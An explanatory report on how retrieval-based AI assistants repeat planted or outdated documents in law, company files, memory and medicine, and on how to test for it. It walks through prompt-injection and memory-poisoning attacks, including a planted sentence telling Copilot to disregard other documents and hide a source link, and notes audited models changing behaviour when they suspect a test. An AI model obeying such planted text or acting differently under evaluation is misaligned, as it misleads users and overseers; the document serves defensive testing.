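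Finding a conflict between documents doesn't show which one is wrong. Mantravadi and colleagues give the example of two clauses, one requiring 30 days' notice and the other 90. If a statute sets the period at 90 days, a system can look it up. If no statute applies, retrieving more law won't help, and someone has to find the signed contract or ask the parties.

### The missing adoption rate for legal advice

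PARCEL tests whether a model can check a claim when told to, and LegalWiz tests whether software notices a conflict. Neither benchmark measures an adoption rate or tests a lawyer's AI assistant that searches a corpus containing a false decision or an altered contract and then gives advice. Mantravadi and colleagues list testing retrieval systems on conflicting evidence as future work.

The nearest figure for commercial legal research tools is a hallucination rate of 17–33% in systems that use RAG, according to UNC Law Library, which cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. Mantravadi and colleagues attribute such errors largely to irrelevant or conflicting sources. Those sources need not be false, so the rate mostly reflects how the tools handle genuine law.

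PARCEL can serve as a proxy for one part of the problem, a brief that misdescribes a real decision, provided that the system fetches the decision and compares the two. LegalWiz roughly indicates how often a detector would notice that one of two contracts had changed. Earlier work on single false documents is a better guide to invented decisions that nothing else in the context contradicts. In that work, even the stronger models often repeated the false material. Models may be more likely to resist an invented ruling on a famous constitutional question than an altered notice period in a private contract.

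## False documents in company files and assistant memory

A travel allowance or a customer's credit limit, like the notice period in a private contract, usually appears only in a company's own files. Often several files give different values for it, and an assistant that searches them can repeat an old value as easily as the current one. Many assistants also save what they read as memories, so they can use a wrong value again in a later task even after someone has corrected the file.

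### Who can write to the files

The table lists the usual entry points for false documents in a company assistant. Arrangements differ, so anyone responsible for such a system should fill in the last two columns for their own company.

| Entry point | Who can usually write to it | Who usually reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Most employees, and outsiders with an editing link | Managers or lawyers for final reports and contracts, nobody for the rest |
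| Wiki | Most employees | The page's owner, if it still has one |
| Support tickets | Customers and support staff | Staff, who check the fix but not every statement in the ticket |
| Email and calendar | Anyone who knows the address | A spam filter, which doesn't check facts |
| Chat and meeting transcripts | Employees, guests and transcription software | Almost nobody |
| Supplier documents | The supplier | A buyer or lawyer for contracts, often nobody for brochures |
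| Web pages | Anyone | Nobody at the company |
| Stored memory | The assistant, using text from any of the other sources | The user, if they open the memory settings |

Informal messages can greatly outnumber edited documents. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) simulates the files of a technology company in proportions intended to be realistic. Chat and email make up about 395,000 of the roughly 500,000 documents, while the wiki has only 5,000. In a company like that, nobody approves the text of about four fifths of the documents the assistant searches. A retriever that ranks passages only by how well they match the question can easily place a colleague's wrong guess about a policy above the policy itself.

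### What access rights leave open

Companies protect files with access rights, which determine who can open or change each one. These rights can keep a junior employee out of the payroll files, but they don't show whether a file is accurate. When an assistant searches the files, a misleading report in a shared folder can affect anyone who has permission to read the folder and asks about the topic, not just the colleagues who open the report. Anyone allowed to save files there can therefore influence the advice other people get.

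*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that a false company document can reach the answers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files. In its example, a saleswoman at a fictional clothing company wanted to harm sales in her region, so she shared a fake report in which sales fell. Her manager's genuine report showed them rising. When an executive asked about sales, Copilot presented both versions with links to the files, so he could see that they conflicted.

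The saleswoman then added a sentence telling Copilot to disregard other documents, and it gave only the false version. Another instruction made it leave out the link to her file. None of this required permission to change the genuine report.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that false information alone wasn't enough to mislead the executive. That was true in their example because Copilot also found the genuine report. If it had found only the fake, nothing would have contradicted it. The team doesn't explain why the answers in the paper combine the genuine report's revenue with the fake report's decline. If Copilot really wrote those answers, an executive who checked only the revenue would have found that it matched the genuine report.

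The fake report began affecting answers one to seven minutes after it appeared, depending on how many documents covered the topic. Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds after the saleswoman deleted it, though any copy of the false answer in another document would have lasted longer. The team measured these delays but not how often the attack worked, and Copilot has changed a good deal since 2024.

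A file from outside the company can have the same effect. If a buyer saves a supplier's brochure to the shared drive, the assistant may use it to answer a question from an engineer in another department, who may not realize that the supplier wrote it.

### Old policies, drafts and duplicate versions

Company files contradict each other even when nobody has planted a false document. A new travel policy comes out, but the old one stays in the folder. Someone copies a budget to edit it, and both versions stay in the files. A draft presentation contains a forecast that the board later changed.

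*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a small artificial corpus covering 60 policy topics, such as parental leave and daily travel allowances. It contains four successive versions of each policy and 18 chat messages that give a wrong value. Only 60 of the 258 items, or about 23%, are both official and current. Choosing the newest item isn't a safe rule, because the wrong chat messages are only one to ten days old.

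Old files also aren't always marked as old. In the earlier guideline test, models nearly always rejected a guideline marked as outdated. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces a harder test, in which only a company document's date shows that it is out of date.

The most detailed results on conflicting records come from *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It simulates 30 workplace projects in which colleagues share results, find errors and send corrections through chat, email, reports and slides. The old records stay in the corpus, as they often do in a real company. The team asked ten models 1,613 questions. Some required a model to deal with conflicting sources, and others required it to say what a value had been at an earlier time. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the models.

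| Model | Records retrieved | Facts stated in a record | Conflicts between sources | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 67.5% | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 77.6% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 67.9% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50 | 78.0% | 46.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10 | 63.1% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50 | 73.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% |

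Conflicts were much harder than simple lookups, but some wrong answers occurred because the models never received the correction. With ten records, the retriever found only 41% of the evidence that the questions required, and with 50 it found 57%. The share of wrong answers also isn't an adoption rate, because a wrong answer could be an outdated value, an unrelated number or a refusal.

Some mistakes came from confusing one version of a document with another. In one project, a revised memo corrected a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a count of 23. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, answered 34 when asked about the new row. In another case, colleagues had moved a deadline from September 1 to September 2. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but it also answered September 2 when asked for the previous deadline. A company could avoid some of these errors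 by deleting old versions, but it may need them. For example, an auditor might ask which lending limit applied on the day someone approved a loan.

Sun and colleagues got better results on 20 questions about documents that contradict each other. GPT-5.4 answered 90% correctly with a keyword search, 80% when it explored the files itself and 60% with an embedding search. The gap between the best and worst methods is only six answers, but accuracy rose with the share of relevant documents each method found (83%, 73% and 55%), which again suggests that much of the problem lies in retrieval.

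### From an old credit limit to a loss

Suppose a wholesaler sells building materials on credit, and one of its customers, Harlow, starts paying late. In March the credit committee cuts Harlow's limit from $500,000 to $200,000 and saves a notice in the finance folder. The sales wiki, an account plan and a colleague's copy of that plan still show the old limit.

In June, Harlow owes $120,000 and wants to order another $300,000 of materials. The account manager asks the assistant whether the order fits within Harlow's credit limit. The retriever returns the committee's notice and the three older documents. The assistant follows the majority and answers that Harlow has $380,000 of credit left, although the new limit leaves only $80,000. The manager approves the order.

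If Harlow then goes bankrupt and pays nothing, the wholesaler loses $420,000. The new limit would have capped the loss at $200,000, so relying on the old one cost at least $220,000.

A dishonest salesperson seeking a commission could cause the same loss by changing the figure on an updated wiki page back to $500,000. The number would look plausible because it used to be correct.

The manager could have caught the error by opening the committee's notice, if the assistant had linked to it. A more reliable safeguard is an order system that reads the limit from the accounting records and blocks any order above it, whatever the assistant advised. This works only if someone has entered the new limit in those records. It also doesn't help with decisions that involve no order, such as choosing a supplier or a market to enter.

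### How a false statement becomes a memory

An assistant with memory can repeat the mistake after someone has corrected the wiki. It happens in four steps:

1. The assistant reads the old limit while helping with the June order.
2. The assistant, or separate memory software, saves "Harlow's credit limit is $500,000" for later use. The note may not include the name or date of the page.
3. In August the manager asks for a sales proposal for Harlow, and the software retrieves the note because it concerns the same customer.
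4. The assistant drafts terms based on $500,000.

Attackers can exploit the same process by sending an email or publishing a page that the assistant will read. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia contrasts this with ordinary prompt injection, whose effect usually ends with the conversation. A false memory can influence a conversation weeks later, when the attacker is no longer involved.

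The earlier formula for adoption needs another factor here, because the assistant must first save the statement:

P(affects a later task) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(used | retrieved)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Hidden in Memory*. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make assistants save a false memory about the user, then tested whether the memory affected new conversations. The table gives their results for false preferences and beliefs when the later question was on a related topic.

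| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, the product is about 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 = 0.50. The team reported combined rates of 41% to 74% across its six models. When the later question was unrelated, the rate was 1% or less. For memories meant to change how an assistant used its tools, such as where it sent files, the combined rate on related tasks ranged from 3% to 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of those memories.

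These results are for an attacker who used another model to refine the instructions over many attempts. A cruder attack disguised as a user review made DeepSeek V4 Pro save the false preference or belief 79% of the time and GPT-5.5 4% of the time. It never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Attackers can mislead an assistant by giving it a false fact, without giving it a command. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) gave assistants with five different memory designs a simulated week of office email and calendar entries, then sent them malicious messages. One message falsely gave the attacker's address as a colleague's new email address. When the user later asked the assistant to write to that colleague, it used the attacker's address. On average, the assistants saved about 98% of the malicious messages and acted on about 60%. The high saving rate is unsurprising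 because such assistants tend to keep nearly everything.

The team wrote each attack both as a command and as a milder false statement or polite request. A model they asked to look for prompt injection flagged 85% of the commands but only 6% of the milder versions. Rai's detector had the same weakness with false passages in documents.

Torres and colleagues had more success with a defense designed for memory. It checked each message's source and potential for harm before saving it, and screened memories again when the assistant retrieved them. The strictest version reduced the attack's success rate to below 12% on three of the four models, and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B. It barely affected the assistants' ordinary work, but the attackers in the test didn't know about the defense, so they didn't try to get around it.

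### Why some memories fade and others spread

A false memory is stored alongside everything else an assistant has saved, so it may not affect later tasks. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in one tool result and followed its effects through later tasks. Under a basic version of the attack, an assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems it used.

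Four of the five systems saved the instruction almost every time, so the difference came mostly from retrieval. The systems retrieved it for 33% to 90% of later tasks. Graphiti, which had the lowest rate, keeps the original text but returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one run, it stored the instruction word for word but returned facts that didn't include it.

In a separate test, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, and the attack succeeded in only 0–5% of later tasks. This suggests that an assistant someone has used for months is at lower risk, but an attacker still has many chances to succeed over many tasks. With a system called Memora, the attack worked in 5% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of the runs.

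An assistant can also save its own work, including any falsehood in it. In the basic test, such copies contributed to 18–40% of the cases in which the planted instruction came back, so deleting the original memory wouldn't have been enough. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents that save and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

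### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses already try to influence what assistants remember. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in links that people had received by email. These attempts typically use a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and free tools make the buttons easy to add.

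The request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a defense that distrusts only documents may miss it. Fact-checking doesn't help much either, because a company can look up a customer's credit limit but not whether a supplier is the "best" or a website is "trusted".

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant recommends the company that planted the memory, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions. Microsoft observed the links, but it doesn't report how many people clicked them, how many assistants saved the memory or whether any recommendation changed. The effects varied between assistants, and several previously reported attacks no longer worked on Copilot.

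Users can protect themselves by looking through their assistant's saved memories and deleting any they don't recognize. Security teams can search company email for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" already in the request. A buyer can also ask the assistant for the reasons behind a recommendation and check them independently.

### Demonstrations and actual losses

The evidence that these failures can happen is much stronger than the evidence on how often they cause harm. Most of the figures come from simulated offices and artificial documents, and tests on commercial products are mainly demonstrations.

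In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), Håkon Måløy describes a demonstration attack on Copilot in Microsoft Word. A malicious source document made Copilot put altered figures into a new document, and the new document could then affect other documents in the same way. Microsoft confirmed the behavior in March 2026 and tried two fixes, but Måløy could still reproduce it when he published his findings in July. He recommends treating outside documents as untrusted and reviewing both the source and the finished text, though neither step fully solves the problem.

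Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their attacks on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the intended memory on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so this isn't a general success rate. An older method called MINJA planted false memories more than 95% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, but a later paper pointed out that those tests used idealized conditions.

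None of this research measures how much money a company lost because its assistant relied on a false document. To measure that loss, a company would have to know which documents the assistant had used and what its staff would have decided with accurate ones. After Harlow's bankruptcy, the wholesaler might blame the account manager and never look at the wiki page.

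## Testing how often a system repeats a planted falsehood

The wholesaler could have tested before Harlow's June order whether its assistant would repeat an old credit limit. Its staff would have had to copy the system, leave an old limit in the copied wiki and ask the question the account manager later asked. Published rates of how often systems repeat planted falsehoods can't replace this test, because they come from other models, documents and questions.

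### Choosing decisions and writing falsehoods

The testers should first list the decisions people make with the assistant's help, then pick those where a false answer could do harm before anyone noticed. A hospital might test questions about drug doses and allergies, and a law firm might test questions about filing deadlines. If someone always checks the answer to a question against the original record, that question can be tested later.

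Experts in the field being tested should write the falsehoods. A pharmacist knows which wrong dose would look normal to a colleague, while a programmer may pick one so absurd that any model would reject it. For each case, the expert should write down the true answer, the false one and the harm the false one could cause before anyone sees the model's answers. The test set should include ordinary errors as well as falsehoods an attacker might write. It should also mix facts a model could have learned in training with facts that exist only in the organization's files.

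Suppose a hospital is testing an assistant that drafts discharge letters. A pharmacist picks the record of a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, who takes 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day. She writes a clinic note that gives the dose as 10 mg twice a day. The error is plausible because doctors prescribe that dose for the first week after some blood clots.

Published tests are often less realistic than this. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies of how medical models cope with altered or misleading input. Only 11 used scenarios that a clinician could plausibly bring to a model in routine work. Another three mixed plausible and implausible scenarios. In 15 of the remaining 19, the main problem was deceptive intent, such as asking a model to explain why a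 wrong exam answer was right. Involving experts from the relevant medical field didn't guarantee realism, since 19 of the 33 studies did so but only eight of those used plausible scenarios.

The other studies may still be useful. In their review, Chang and colleagues count false information as plausible if it could come from a patient's faulty memory or a mistake at a shift handover. A forged guideline is meant to deceive, so a test that uses one might fail this standard and still be the right test for that threat. They recommend using both kinds of test. They also excluded studies of pure summarization, which is a large part of what AI assistants in hospitals do.

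Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how the behavior changed. Those audits looked for misconduct, so they don't show whether a model reads a patient's chart more carefully when it suspects a test. Testers can still avoid clues such as a patient named "Test Patient".

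### Placing the falsehood and running each case

The false document should enter the copied system the way a real one would. Testers should give the pharmacist's note an ordinary author, date and layout, add it to the copied record, and let the usual software process it. Pasting the note straight into the model's context would skip the retriever. Testers should also record whether the note reached the context each time, so that they can report how often the system retrieved it separately from how often the model adopted its claim.

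Each case needs a run with the falsehood and a run without it. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses a similar baseline. Its researchers first asked each exam question unmodified and kept only those the model answered correctly.

Suppose the hospital has 200 cases. The falsehood appears in 10 answers without the false documents and in 70 with them, including the same 10. The reported rate should exclude those 10 cases, which leaves 60 changed answers out of 190, or about 32%. Reporting 70 out of 200, or 35%, would attribute errors to the documents that the system makes without them.

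A third run, with a true note in place of the false one, helps separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of adding any text. It also shows whether the system still uses true documents, which matters once the hospital adds a defense.

Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers should run each case several times. If a model puts the wrong dose in one letter out of ten, a single run will probably miss the error. Testers should also vary the wording, because small changes in wording, order or tone can shift a medical recommendation when the facts stay the same, as *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* notes.

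The copy should match the working system, including its instructions and access rights, except that it must not be able to send letters, place orders or write to real records. If the assistant has a memory, the testers need to reset it between runs, or a falsehood from one case could turn up in the next. They should keep a list of every planted document outside the system, so that they can remove them all before anyone reuses the copy. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

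### Scoring the answers

An answer can contain a falsehood in more than one way, so testers should record several scores for each answer. The examples use the false apixaban dose.

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | The answer states the falsehood as fact | It lists 10 mg twice a day as the patient's dose |
| Elaborated | The answer adds details or reasons that build on the falsehood | It explains why this patient needs a high dose |
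| Acted on | The system uses the falsehood in a recommendation, document or tool call | It puts 10 mg in the discharge letter |
| Flagged | The answer warns that the statement may be wrong | It asks a pharmacist to confirm the dose |
| Corrected | The answer rejects the falsehood and gives the truth | It gives 5 mg and points to the prescription record |

Suppose the assistant tells the doctor that a clinic note lists 10 mg twice a day, that this is higher than usual for atrial fibrillation, and that someone should confirm it. The draft letter it attaches lists 10 mg with no warning. A researcher who gives credit for any warning would count this as a success, but one who reads the letter would count it as a failure, because the patient's family doctor will receive the wrong dose and may never see the warning.

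This kind of scoring choice has affected published results. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) audited five models' answers about orthodontics and usually counted it as a serious error when an answer described a treatment protocol that didn't exist. But an answer with a phrase of doubt anywhere in it was not counted this way, even if it went on to describe the protocol. Ignoring such phrases would have raised the share of answers with serious errors from 13.0% to 14.4%. The change was small, but it could be much larger for a model that adds a caution to every answer.

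The safest rule for an advisory system is to count a falsehood as adopted if the system states it as fact or acts on it, even if warnings appear elsewhere. Testers can then report separately how many falsehoods the system flagged or corrected. They also need a score for refusals and omissions, such as a letter that leaves out the apixaban dose.

Two people should score at least a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them or which defense was active. If software scores the rest, the testers should first compare its scores with the human ones. Allaf and Ozcan's software flagged 53 answers for numerical claims without adequate support. When they read these answers independently, they agreed that only nine contained a wrong number.

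### How many tests are enough

A system that passes every test may still repeat a planted falsehood in use. If its true adoption rate (how often it repeats the falsehood) is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 tests therefore supports, at the usual 95% confidence level, only the conclusion that the true rate is below about 1%.

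Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, a system that repeats a planted falsehood in none of n tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and more if any failures occur.

| Failures observed | Highest plausible rate after 300 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 3,000 |
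| 1 | 1.6% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 6,300 |

Most systems in the studies above failed so often that such large tests are unnecessary. If an assistant adopts the falsehood in 40 of a hospital's 100 test cases, the true rate probably lies between 31% and 50%, which is enough to show that the system needs work. Comparing two versions takes more cases. A tester needs about 200 independent cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adoption rate from 20% to 10%. Using the same cases for both versions can change that number. Allaf and Ozcan calculated that their 100 questions gave only a 56% chance of detecting the six-point gap in serious errors they observed between the best and worst models.

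This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated runs of one case are not. Thirty cases run ten times each produce 300 answers, but if each case always turns out the same way, the hospital has learned no more than it would from running each case once. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could then be nearly 10%.

The orthodontic audit suggests that this is a serious problem. Allaf and Ozcan measured how similar the outcomes were when different models answered the same question, on a scale where 0 means no more alike than for different questions and 1 means completely alike. The figure was 0.07 for errors of any kind but 0.83 for serious ones. A common formula for the equivalent number of independent tests is:

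n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per case and r is the similarity between them. With 300 answers, ten runs per case and a similarity of 0.83, the result is about 35. This is a rough guide, because the audit compared different models and asked each one every question only once. But a tester with a limited budget will usually learn more about the overall rate by adding new cases than by rerunning old ones.

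Thirty rewordings of the apixaban case add little for the same reason. The hospital needs to test different patients, drugs and kinds of document. Even then, the result applies only to the sort of falsehood its experts thought of, and passing 3,000 tests with typing errors doesn't establish a limit on what a skilled attacker could do.

### Counting serious errors separately

An adoption rate counts every falsehood equally, so an assistant with a lower rate can be more dangerous. Suppose one assistant adopts 30 falsehoods in 300 tests, and two of them could seriously injure a patient. Another adopts only 12 in the same number of tests, but nine of them could cause such an injury.

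The orthodontic audit shows how much the error rate can depend on which errors are counted. Allaf and Ozcan gave the five models 100 questions, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a bracket system that doesn't exist. The models had no documents or search tools, so the planted falsehoods were in the questions themselves. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained something false or unsupported, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that Allaf and Ozcan classed as able to change a patient's treatment.

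Most of the difference came from unverified references. In 78 answers, the only fault was that a reference lookup had failed for technical reasons, so nobody knew whether the reference existed. Leaving out these answers lowers the figure from 89.8% to 74.2%.

The measure also changed how far apart the models were:

| Model | Any unsupported content | Errors that could change treatment |
|---|---|---|
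| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Llama gave almost 11 references per answer and Claude gave three, so Llama had many more chances to get one wrong. A dental clinic that chose a model by the first column would mostly be choosing one that cites fewer sources. The audit was too small to detect modest differences, so the second column doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

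Serious errors appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to questions with an invented element (26.7%) and in five of the 275 answers to questions without one (1.8%). The scoring accounts for part of this difference, because an answer could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question contained a fabrication. The scoring rules also put a made-up study in a less serious category than a made-up protocol, so questions about skull measurements and tooth movement led to serious errors 70% of the time, while questions about cases and landmark studies never did.

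Allaf and Ozcan wrote those rules themselves, and no outside clinician rated the answers. Under other definitions they tried, the share of serious errors ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by having clinicians rate the harm of each planted falsehood before the test and the model's response to it afterward.

A test also needs many dangerous cases to show that a system almost never repeats dangerous falsehoods. If only 40 of a hospital's 300 cases involve a dangerous falsehood and the system repeats none of them, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as about 7%.

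### What developers report about current models

A buyer might look for an adoption rate in the developer's documentation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), their system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests, has sections on prompt injection and honesty.

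A prompt injection test wouldn't cover the false apixaban note in the hospital chart, because the note contains no command. An honesty test may not help either, because a model that accurately repeats the note isn't lying.

Anthropic's summaries for slightly older models also omit tests of plain false statements in documents. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports its best result to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The agentic safety tests it lists for that model, like those for Opus 5, cover malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and prompt injection. Good results on hidden commands are useful because many of the attacks on company assistants and courts used such commands, but they don't measure how often a model adopts a planted falsehood.

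A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The caution concerns tests of the model's alignment, but it applies equally when a system repeats none of the falsehoods planted in a test.

Anyone considering GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2 for advisory work should ask whether the vendor has tested the model with false statements that contain no instructions, and how often the model adopted them. The rates for false facts in the studies above come from earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a buyer can't assume that a newer model does better.

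### Medicine, law and business compared

The table brings together results from the three settings. "Counted out of" gives the denominator for each result.

| Setting and entry point | Study | What the model faced | Models | Counted out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: discharge note | Omar and colleagues | One fabricated recommendation | 20 models | Neutral questions about claims in discharge notes | 46.1% accepted |
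| Medicine: web page | Amirshahi and colleagues | A false page with no correct page beside it | GPT-5 | Neutral questions not about COVID-19 | 97.4% not correct |
| Medicine: guideline tool | Gorenshtein and colleagues | An altered guideline beside the authentic one | 21 models | Choices between the two | 40.6% chose the altered one |
| Law: brief | Demir and Canbaz | A claim that contradicts a court decision | Seven models with the full decision | Contradicted claims | 4.3% marked as supported |
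| Law: contracts and policies | Mantravadi and colleagues | Contradictions between two documents | GPT-4o combined with a small model | Known contradictions | 23.5% missed |
| Business: company files | Lee, Kim and colleagues | Old and corrected records together | GPT-5.6 Sol with 50 records | Questions about conflicting sources | 44.8% not correct |
| Business: email | Torres and colleagues | Malicious messages, some with false facts | Four models with memory | Malicious messages | About 60% acted on |

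The 4.3% does not show that legal assistants are the safest, because the legal and medical studies used different designs. Demir and Canbaz told the models to check a claim and gave them the genuine decision to check it against, whereas Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a false page and nothing to contradict it. If the two teams had swapped designs, the medical figure might well have been the lower one.

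The results also measure different kinds of behavior. Guessing between the two guidelines would have given a result of about 50%. The result for company files also counts refusals and unrelated answers. Only the email result in the table measures actions, and some of the emails contained commands.

A fair comparison would use the same model in all three fields and change one fact of the same kind in each, such as a dose in medicine, a notice period in law and a credit limit in business. The false document would reach the model by a realistic route, and the same number of true documents would contradict it in each field. The model would then draft something that depended on the fact, and the same people would score all the drafts by the same rules.

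Even matched adoption rates wouldn't show which setting has the most false answers, because that also depends on how often a false document turns up. Suppose a hospital assistant answers 50,000 questions a year, and one in 200 brings a false document into the context. At an adoption rate of 10%, it gives 25 false answers a year. A law firm's assistant with the same adoption rate also gives 25 if it answers 5,000 questions a year and one in 20 brings in a false document. Either organization can estimate how often this happens by checking the documents its assistant is given for a random sample of real questions.

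## Telling the model to doubt its documents

If tests show that a hospital's assistant repeats false doses, the quickest remedy to try is a warning prompt, an instruction telling the model to doubt or check its documents. A developer can add one in a minute without changing the model or the corpus. In most tests, warnings make models adopt false claims less often, sometimes much less often. But many falsehoods remain in the answers, and warnings can also make a model reject true statements.

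### Four kinds of warning

| Kind | Example | What the model needs to benefit from it |
|---|---|---|
| General caution | "The documents below may contain errors." | Some reason to suspect one statement more than another |
| Order to verify | "Check every dose against the prescription record before using it." | A reliable record it can read |
| Permission not to know | "If you don't recognize a test or disease, say so." | A sense of which terms are real |
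| Request to list conflicts | "List any contradictions between the documents, then answer." | A second document that contradicts the false one |

A warning doesn't identify the false statement, so the model has to find it using its training or other text in the context. If a patient's chart mentions an allergy only once and the entry is wrong, none of these warnings can reveal the error.

General instructions can have very little effect. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) examines how models judge drugs when a genetic mutation makes a patient resistant to treatment. Telling seven models that their judgment should reflect the evidence on the particular mutation changed how often they endorsed a drug by only 0.9 percentage points on average. Quoting a specific conclusion in the prompt lowered endorsement by 35.3 points. Specific content seems to influence models far more than general advice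 does, so a general warning may not counteract a specific falsehood.

### A test with invented medical terms

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested a general warning on six models. They used 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had validated. The team had planted a single invented detail in every case, such as a disease that doesn't exist, a made-up blood test or a fictitious finding on a scan or physical examination.

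Each model answered under three conditions: with its standard settings, with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, and at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word. With six models and 300 cases, this produced 5,400 answers. The cases came in short and long versions, and 300 cases in both versions would have produced 10,800 answers. The 300 may therefore count each version separately, which would mean the test contains only 150 different cases.

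On average, the models adopted the false detail 66% of the time without the caution and 44% with it. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature made no significant difference, which makes sense because removing chance won't correct a model whose most probable answer treats an invented disease as real.

Published summaries can make the caution look more effective than it was. Mount Sinai quotes Eyal Klang, a senior author, describing a reduction of "nearly in half", but the average fell by a third. The study's abstract gives a range of 50–82% "across models and prompting methods", which excludes GPT-4o's 23%. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives 50–82.7% for the default settings, but the best model's default rate was 53%. The 50% probably comes from the temperature test.

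According to Medical Economics, an answer counted as adoption if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer that expressed doubt or left the detail out counted as a success.

### Why GPT-5 did worse without a warning and better with one

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. The model adopted the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, and a single warning prompt reduced this to 7.67%. The abstract doesn't give the number of runs, but it was probably 300, as with the earlier models, because 23 out of 300 is 7.67%. Another part of the study used 500 cases, but no whole number out of 500 gives that percentage. If so, GPT-5 adopted the fabricated detail in 195 of the 300 runs without the warning.

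The table compares the two experiments. The figures for the five other models follow from the published averages.

| Model | No warning | With the warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five models other than GPT-4o | about 69% | about 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

This is probably because GPT-5 follows instructions more closely. Someone who gives a model a patient case and asks for an interpretation implies that the case is accurate, so a model that follows instructions well interprets the invented test along with everything else. When the instructions say that the case may be wrong, the model follows that instruction too and looks for errors. Jeripity Venkata's experiment fits this explanation because changing the instructions lowered adoption far more in GPT-5.5 than in DeepSeek V3.

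Medical knowledge probably helps too, since a warned model can reject an invented disease only if it can recognize real ones, and a newer model may recognize more of them. Neither explanation has been tested directly. GPT-5 may also have adopted more details without the warning simply because it wrote more about each case.

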